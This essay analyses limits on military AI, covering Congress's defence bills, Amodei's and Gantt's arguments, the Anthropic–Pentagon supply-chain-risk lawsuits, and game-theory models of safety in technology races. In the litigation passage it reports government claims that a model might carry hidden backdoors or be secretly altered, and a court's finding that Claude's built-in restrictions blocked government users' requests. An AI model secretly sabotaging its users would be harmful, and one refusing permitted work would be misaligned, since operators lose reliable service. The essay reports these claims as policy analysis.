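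Bowne, a lawyer in the US armed forces, surveyed decision-makers at commercial AI firms of different sizes and levels of defence experience, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. His questions included whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology. He concluded that the industry finds the Pentagon an attractive customer, and that contract law and procurement practice are among the biggest obstacles to working with it. Firms prefer contracts they can negotiate, sign quickly and adjust as the work goes on.

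Ethical concerns are therefore probably not why most AI firms avoid the Pentagon, and simpler contracts would probably attract more of them than stricter limits would. Bowne did think ethics mattered, since he recommended that the department develop an ethical framework with industry, universities and international partners. But he finished his thesis in February 2023, almost three years before the "any lawful use" order, and a survey of the whole industry is weak evidence about the handful of companies that build the most capable models. If one of those companies refuses to work without limits, its absence could matter more than the willingness of a hundred smaller firms.

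### Protection against abuse at home

Amodei also argues for limits in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but he is less concerned with how well a democracy fights than with whether it remains a democracy. He writes that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". He argues that repression requires many people, since even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them will refuse to do terrible things. Democracies have further safeguards that stop leaders from turning the army and the intelligence services on the population. AI could weaken all these checks, because a few people might operate a drone army or watch an entire country without anyone else's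 cooperation.

Hill and Gerras predict that authoritarian rulers will want autonomous weapons because human troops can refuse orders. Amodei sees that possibility of refusal as a protection that a democracy should keep.

Amodei doesn't think existing law is enough. He writes that the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution. Until recently, nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and combine them into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He therefore treats domestic mass surveillance as a "bright red line", along with mass propaganda.

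Amodei is less strict about autonomous weapons, which he says have legitimate uses in defending democracies such as Ukraine and Taiwan. He still asks for great caution, guardrails and perhaps oversight by branches of government other than the executive. The essay therefore supports Anthropic's contractual ban on mass surveillance more strongly than its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which Amodei defended in February mainly by saying the technology was not yet reliable.

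One objection is that protecting against abuse at home does not help win a war abroad. Amodei would largely accept this. He wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and he would deny China advanced chips to help democracies do so. He also hopes that limits within democracies will set a precedent for an international taboo, though that depends on how other governments respond.

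A harder problem is that his safeguard could conflict with his military aim. If a drone army is safe only when many people must cooperate to use it, it may be slower and need more personnel than an enemy's. The conflict is smaller if the cooperation happens before the fighting. A government could require several officials, including some outside the executive, to approve the release of a large autonomous force, and then let its weapons engage at machine speed within limits those officials set. That would do little to slow individual engagements, but it would delay the first response to a surprise attack unless the officials had agreed in advance on what the force could do without their approval.

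## The case that it depends on who else is bound and who sets the rule

Some people think limits can strengthen or weaken a force, depending on whether rivals accept the same ones. Others care more about who wrote the limits, and think only public law can make them legitimate and lasting. The political theorist Elke Schwarz objects to asking whether limits help or hurt a force. She thinks people who ask how to make weapons comply with rules have stopped asking whether the weapons will lead to more violence.

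### Limits that rivals share

Suppose two navies with armed drones face each other, and each considers a rule that a person must confirm every shot. If both adopt the rule, both fire a few seconds later, so neither gains an advantage, and an accidental war becomes less likely. If only one adopts it, only that navy fires later, and it gets only part of the safety because the other side's drones can still fire by mistake. On this reasoning, a government should negotiate for both sides to adopt the rule rather than adopt it alone.

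Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has applied this reasoning to a different kind of limit. *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026) reports that when the company loosened its policy on which models are too dangerous to release, he said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic kept its two bans on military use even though this badly hurt the company, so it evidently doesn't apply this reasoning to every limit.

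People who favour shared limits attach conditions to them. Hill and Gerras want both sides to have the weapon before they agree to limits, and want the agreement to cover use rather than development. Jacob Scott, a US Army chaplain writing in War Room (2025), adds that controlling autonomous weapons through deterrence requires the means to retaliate, the will to do so, and clear communication of that will to the opponent. A rival would then expect retaliation for breaking the agreement. The agreement must also include the enemies that matter, and Carlini considers it impossible to include militias and terrorist groups.

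Washington and Beijing may be moving towards a shared limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The reasoning works best for limits that trade speed for safety, and badly for limits that make a weapon more useful whatever the enemy does, such as confining a drone to an area that friendly troops can avoid. A country also doesn't need to wait for China to do the same before it restricts surveillance of its own citizens.

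Hill and Gerras's advice to build first also carries a risk. Each side's programme gives the other a reason to continue, and by the time the two sides negotiate, both may have factories and trained units that depend on the weapon. Hill and Gerras can accept this risk because they expect Russia and China to build autonomous weapons anyway. If that expectation is wrong, their advice would help cause the race they want to control.

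### Limits made in public law

David Gantt, a law student at Harvard, agrees with both of Anthropic's bans but thinks the company should not have been the one to set them. He calls the practice "reverse regulation", in which private firms dictate how public institutions may use a technology. Hegseth also objects to companies setting limits, but he concludes that the Pentagon should be free to use AI in any lawful way, while Gantt concludes that elected representatives should write the limits.

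Gantt argues that contract terms are fragile as well as undemocratic. A new chief executive or board could revise them quietly. Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, at a valuation near one trillion dollars, and Gantt expects its duties to shareholders to count against keeping a costly ban. He also doubts that the terms could be enforced. Even if Anthropic learned of a breach and proved it, he thinks judges would be very reluctant to restrain a president's use of AI in military operations.

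Gantt's most original argument is that private limits can prevent better public ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect without protests or hearings, and voters would have learned less about the administration's plans for military AI. He cites the Church Committee as a precedent for setting limits publicly. This post-Watergate Senate inquiry exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. Public anger followed, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

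The usual reply is that the law has not caught up and that Congress is too dysfunctional to fix it soon. Amodei's example of the recorded conversations shows that a company that waits for Congress may help build a lawful surveillance system in the meantime. Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible lack of protection.

That answer is not fully convincing. Gantt himself complains that Congress failed to deal with the harms of browser cookies, Facebook's Like button and infinite scrolling, even though no company's red lines were holding back public pressure in those cases. A contract can also protect people while legislators work on a statute. Anthropic seems to want both. When the government forced it to disable its newest models in June 2026, it called for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

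But Gantt is right that a statute would last longer than a contract. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board also could not waive it. A statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not escape a limit by switching companies, and a company would not lose business by respecting it. It would also be more practical for the armed forces, because officers could learn one rule instead of a different one for each model.

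An American statute would still not bind rivals. It would satisfy Gantt, but someone who opposes limits that rivals don't share could object to it as strongly as to Anthropic's contract.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Until now, Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to report on military AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes how it does this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The act for fiscal year 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. The Pentagon can still waive the rules in Directive 3000.09, but the 2026 act requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days each time it does. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and how long it should last.

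The 2026 act also orders a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. At the pace Hegseth wants, the department may have replaced many of today's models by then. To count as major, a system must also have at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that powerful systems with few users might escape assessment, and a model that helps 50 officers choose targets could be one of them.

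The proposals for fiscal year 2027 go further. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. Besides turning the directive's senior reviews into law, the draft contains several new rules, according to the Arms Control Association:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control.
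- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and incident reports could greatly improve accountability. But the Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt, and the Pentagon has requested a budget that would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

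The committee did not set out to stop autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting, and its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, also see important gaps in civilian protection.

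The version that the House Armed Services Committee approved on 5 June leaves more to the Pentagon, but it addresses the gap in Directive 3000.09 for software that only gives advice. It would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including those that develop targets. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He said the department had used a lot of such software to plan strikes in the war with Iran. Planners with different kinds of expertise normally check one another's work, but Clark said it is almost impossible to understand how an AI reached its decision.

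Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told the magazine that such software "begs for legislative oversight", but he thought it would be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves. The durability that Gantt values therefore has a drawback, because a rule that a defence secretary cannot casually waive is also slow to change when it becomes obsolete. Congress can update the rule through the yearly defence bill, but it may not do so.

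Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, while the Senate had only its committee's version. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors that same month.

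The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a $1.15 trillion bill, includes standards for autonomous systems that defend against small drones and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The bill was still not law on 8 December, the date on its text. The Senate committee's AI rules will bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a version that includes them and the president signs it.

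### Schwarz's objection to compliance

Even a limit that Congress wrote and China accepted might not satisfy Schwarz (2026), who teaches at Queen Mary University of London. In September 2026, she argued in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* that the debate has shrunk to a technical problem, with researchers and officials asking how to build responsibility into a system's design or make it comply with the law of war. She calls this work important, but points out that an act can be lawful and still be wrong. A label such as "responsible AI" can therefore make people who have dealt only with the rules feel that they have dealt with the ethics too.

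Schwarz has a more demanding idea of responsibility. She traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return, and concludes that being responsible means answering to other people. On her view, a force that acts responsibly must treat everyone its violence affects as a human being rather than a data point. She would ask whether present choices are "likely to propel us into a more violent future" instead of how to make weapons legally compliant.

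A 2020 essay from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, lists risks that include a lower threshold for going to war and soldiers becoming less sensitive to violence. Another danger is commercial. The Carnegie Council's introduction to an interview with Schwarz describes a military technology industry that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons.

If Schwarz is right, some of the benefits that supporters claim for limits look like dangers. A commander will send out a predictable drone more often than an unpredictable one. That would be a success under the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, but in Schwarz's view it might be a step towards more violence, because the limit made the weapon easier to use.

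The best answer to her is that refusing to build a weapon can also lead to violence. An aggressor may attack a country because it lacks the weapon, or the country may fight with older weapons that kill more bystanders. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) accepts that ethical conduct is more than technical compliance, but holds that every option available to leaders does harm. Scott argues that a person still decides to use an autonomous weapon, and that such weapons might cause fewer unintended civilian deaths. Officers deciding on a strike also need rules they can follow now, whatever their country should have built years earlier.

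This answer does not resolve Schwarz's question, but makes it partly a question of numbers. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike but leads a government to order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. If the number of strikes increases by only a quarter, deaths fall by more than a third. The total could also fall if deterrence prevents some wars, or rise if an arms race starts others. Neither Schwarz's concern about violence nor Scott's hope for precision settles which effect is larger.

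### The facts in dispute

The positions rest on different values, but they also make claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- How often do limits delay or block lawful operations, and how often do they prevent costly failures? Hegseth needs the losses to outweigh the savings.
- Does a person who approves strikes catch the software's mistakes in the time available?
- Do looser targeting rules help a force win, or do they mainly kill more civilians?
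- When one side holds back, can its rivals tell, and do they hold back too? The case for waiting until others agree is weaker if restraint by one side tends to spread.
- Does caution by one side in a technology race make the others more careful, or does it encourage them to rush ahead?
- Which shared limits on weapons have states kept in the past, and how did they check on each other?
- How quickly can an armed force replace a capable supplier after a dispute over terms?
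- Do allies, voters and engineers give more support to a force because of its limits?
- Do AI weapons make governments readier to use force, and does any increase in fighting outweigh the gains in precision?

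## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the fullest test so far of whether a supplier's limits on the use of its AI endanger military operations, because the lawsuits required both sides to produce evidence. Two federal courts considered much the same events under different laws. In August 2026, Judge Lin in California found the company's designation as a supply-chain risk unlawful. In September, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation.

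### Two years of use under the bans

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not regard the bans as a security risk at the time. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

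Lin also found that the government had no specific reason to believe Anthropic had ever tried to interfere with an operation. This is some evidence that the bans did little harm. It would be stronger if the Pentagon had been trying to use Claude for the banned purposes in those years, since a ban does no harm if nobody attempts what it forbids.

### The negotiations

In autumn 2025, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Between 4 December and 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language.

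Amodei defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He defended the weapons ban by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough. In an email on 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

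But Anthropic also said that giving up the bans would "contradict our deeply held values". Better models and more testing could eventually resolve an objection about reliability, but not a moral one. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to doubt that the disagreement would go away as Claude improved.

Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of allowing all lawful uses. Meanwhile, both sides were arguing in public. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

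On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. Still, he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the bans.

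These threats are hard to reconcile, because nobody would want to compel the supply of software they thought an enemy might sabotage. One explanation is that Hegseth was bargaining with whatever powers he had, which would suggest that he saw the designation as a way to apply pressure rather than as a judgement about security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" but that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He added that AI could undermine democratic values rather than defend them in a narrow set of cases. He said Anthropic therefore could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

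### The designations

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

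The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider boycott. When the Northern District of California (2026) temporarily blocked the measures in March, Lin pointed out that a company could have lost its defence work for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. She also noted that the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to a domestic company.

The formal justification came after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one working day later, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's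 products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, from the 2011 defence act, covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers a similar risk from "any person". Appeals under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed separate cases there and in California on 9 March.

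Lin suspended the designation under the 2011 act on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the one under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its supply chain while the cases continued.

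### What remained of Michael's memorandum

Michael's memorandum contained the government's whole rationale for the designation. Most of its claims fared badly before Lin.

| Michael's allegation | Undisputed facts | Lin's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Deployed models are static, and Anthropic cannot access them or shut them down | The government had in effect conceded that this risk was "entirely unfounded" |
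| Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduces new data | A deployed model cannot change by itself; Anthropic must train a replacement | The government did not explain why its own tests would miss drift |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each model on prompts that resemble real tasks | Many software suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to |
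| Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions | Michael later said he meant a discussion of exceptions to the bans | Anthropic sought no restriction beyond its usage policy |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude during active operations | Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use | Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use |
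| Anthropic was increasingly hostile in the press | Both sides had aired their views publicly | The government unlawfully punished protected speech |

The government's argument changed as the case went on. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his next declaration dealt only with updates. By the summer, the government was telling Lin that Anthropic's real-time access was not its "true concern". It feared instead that the company might secretly change a future model to reflect its own "moral and policy judgments".

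This fear is less far-fetched than the original one. Testers see only how a model responds to the prompts they try, so they could miss a change that appears in rare circumstances. But this limit applies to every supplier's models, and the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" systems. The case for treating Anthropic differently therefore depended on the company's motives.

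Lin saw no reason to infer from open disagreement that Anthropic planned secret sabotage, especially when the negotiations had been cordial. A company planning to sabotage its model would arguably do better to sign the Pentagon's terms and keep quiet. Lin also pointed out that, if the danger was secret alteration, accepting "all lawful uses" on 27 February would not have removed it.

Of the claims in the dispute, Anthropic's alleged approval role comes closest to a practical military problem. Michael traced it to a meeting on 4 December, where he said Anthropic's leaders told officials to phone the company for any exception to a ban. Anthropic could reasonably see exceptions as flexibility, but officers might have found an absolute ban easier to plan around, because they would not have had to guess whether the company would grant an exception.

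### Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand and misapplied the 2011 act. She read that act as aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms.

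She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress and the Pentagon's regulations require. He had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to six committees contained no such explanation. The regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

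The government further weakened its case through its later dealings with Anthropic. In April, the company introduced a new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Officials might have accepted some risk to get a tool they badly wanted, but if so, they could presumably have managed the risk from Claude too.

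Lin granted only part of what Anthropic asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company lawfully and buy from another supplier.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the judge gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of mission-critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". This argument is better than the one about sabotage because it doesn't assume that Anthropic is hostile. A commander may need to know in advance whether a use is permitted, and people disagree about what counts as autonomous warfare.

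### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under the 2018 act. He noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He wrote that a dispute over whether the contractual bans applied to an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

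Lin had described what appears to be the same dispute much more mildly. In her account, an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a software vendor about the use of Claude, and it was unclear from the record whether the concern was legal, moral or technical. She also gave little weight to the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov.

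The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Under the 2011 act, Lin had to ask whether Anthropic might act as an adversary. The 2018 act covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas could therefore find a risk without calling Anthropic an enemy. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

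The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported stricter regulation of AI. Lin found that officials were punishing the company for its public criticism. She was also reviewing more drastic measures, including Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's boycott. The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because a government could have a lawful reason to keep a product out of its own systems and still act unlawfully by trying to cut the supplier off from other customers.

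On due process, Katsas held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The 2018 act normally requires notice before the decision but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake.

The majority's argument about built-in restrictions is the best evidence in the case that limits can obstruct military work. But the Pentagon excluded Claude after a dispute over contract terms, which do not affect trained refusals. Other suppliers also train their models to refuse some requests. If such refusals make a model a security risk, the same concern applies to suppliers that signed the Pentagon's clause.

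Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

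### OpenAI's deal and the reaction of the industry

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff, in a message that The Information published, that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was writing about a direct competitor on the day he lost the government's business, so his judgement should carry somewhat less weight. Still, if the deal did include such a layer, the Pentagon was willing to accept some kind of safeguard from a supplier. Its objection to Anthropic would then be partly about who controls a limit and how it works, not about whether limits should exist.

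Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company at the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another. Thayer filed the only outside brief listed for the government. Opposition to the designation therefore extended well beyond critics of the armed forces, though someone can oppose the designation without agreeing with the bans.

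### What it cost to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. So for much office work, the government could find a substitute for Claude or do without one.

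The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that Claude was harder to replace there, either because contractors had built it into other products or because military users could not go without it even briefly. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the sabotage argument. If officials thought Anthropic might interfere with operations, they took a serious risk by continuing to use Claude for months during a war. They may have judged a sudden removal more dangerous, but that would mean they valued Claude highly and thought sabotage unlikely.

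Contractors' trade associations told Lin that the dispute had led to terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and "workflows thrown into disarray". To keep their military business, some companies had to redesign products that relied on Claude. This is evidence that time and money were wasted, but not that any operation went worse without Claude. Showing that would require comparing how well the same units did the same tasks before and after they stopped using Claude.

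Anthropic feared much larger losses if all the measures took full effect. It estimated that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about their relationship with it. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because her injunction had already blocked the broadest measures.

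Anthropic survived, and by June it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the September ruling renewed the pressure. According to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at the law firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A smaller supplier with fewer private customers might not survive similar treatment.

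### Limits, trust and procurement law

These consequences have different causes. If the contract had simply ended when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's clause, the armed forces would still have had to replace Claude, so that burden follows from the disagreement over limits. The boycott, the ban at civilian agencies and much of the contractors' confusion came from the government's decision to punish the company. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued at the D.C. Circuit that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

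The case therefore supports a limited version of the Pentagon's complaint. A force that depends heavily on one supplier can face months of disruption if the two fall out over terms, even when the supplier cannot interfere with software already delivered. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by settling the terms before it builds a model into its systems, or by keeping a second model ready. Either precaution would also help if the supplier went bankrupt or raised its prices.

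The rulings are less useful for judging whether Anthropic's bans were wise. Katsas held that weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, which does not mean that Hegseth weighed them correctly. Lin ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, and would have had to do so even if the bans were foolish. Neither judge had to decide whether Claude could safely control a weapon.

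The D.C. Circuit's decision could still affect which limits suppliers adopt. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. A company that wants to avoid the same treatment as Anthropic might drop its limits, stay out of defence work, or leave the limits in the model's training without discussing them openly. The last response would be the worst for a commander, because a written ban is easier to plan around than a hidden refusal.

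## What models of a technology race say about caution

Hegseth, Carlini and Karp all warn that a side that holds back will fall behind its rivals. Analysts can use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when this risk justifies dropping a limit. They can use it to calculate how dangerous a weapon must be before caution is the better choice, though not how dangerous a real weapon is.

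### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. Two states race for a military technology that is worth 100 points to whichever gets it first. If both are careful or both go fast, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one goes fast, its chance rises to 70 per cent and its rival's falls to 30. Going fast also causes accidents, which reduce the result of any state that goes fast by 15 points on average. The table shows one state's average result, and its last row repeats the calculation with an accident loss of 22.5.

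| The state's choice | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 30 |
| Fast, accidents cost 15 | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Fast, accidents cost 22.5 | 70 − 22.5 = 47.5 | 50 − 22.5 = 27.5 |

When the loss from accidents is 15 points, a state scores five points more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both states therefore go fast and score 35 each, although they would have scored 50 each by being careful, a situation known as a prisoner's dilemma. Hegseth would be right to reject a one-sided limit in this case, since a state that was careful alone would score only 30, but both states would gain from a shared limit.

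If an accident takes away 22.5 points, a state scores 2.5 points more by being careful than by going fast, whatever its rival does. A careful state with a fast rival loses the race 70 per cent of the time and scores less than its rival, but it would score even less if it also went fast. Caution can therefore be a state's best choice even when it makes losing the race more likely.

In general, a state does better to be careful if the extra accident loss it would bring on itself by going fast is greater than the value of the prize times the increase in its chance of winning. In the example, that threshold is 100 × 0.2, or 20 points. Going fast may increase a state's chance of winning more against a fast rival than against a careful one, which would make the threshold higher against a fast rival. If the accident loss falls between the two thresholds, each state wants to be careful only if the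 other is. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

### How hostility, numbers and information affect the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

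A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by *μ*. Each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the team also adds to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Every team therefore chooses a safety level of *s* =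 *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.

The researchers solved the model again for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
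| Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In these models, danger usually rises with the number of teams and falls as hostility between them decreases. More surprisingly, information can also increase the danger. A team that has no idea whether it is ahead has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones take risks to compensate. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts corners on safety to stay ahead.

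When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. It can therefore take every precaution and still win only if its lead is at least *e*.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the better performer doesn't always win. It calls a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. Cutting corners gains a state less in an indecisive race, so states usually take fewer risks. In a simulation of a very hostile race, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when a lead of 0.1 gave a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

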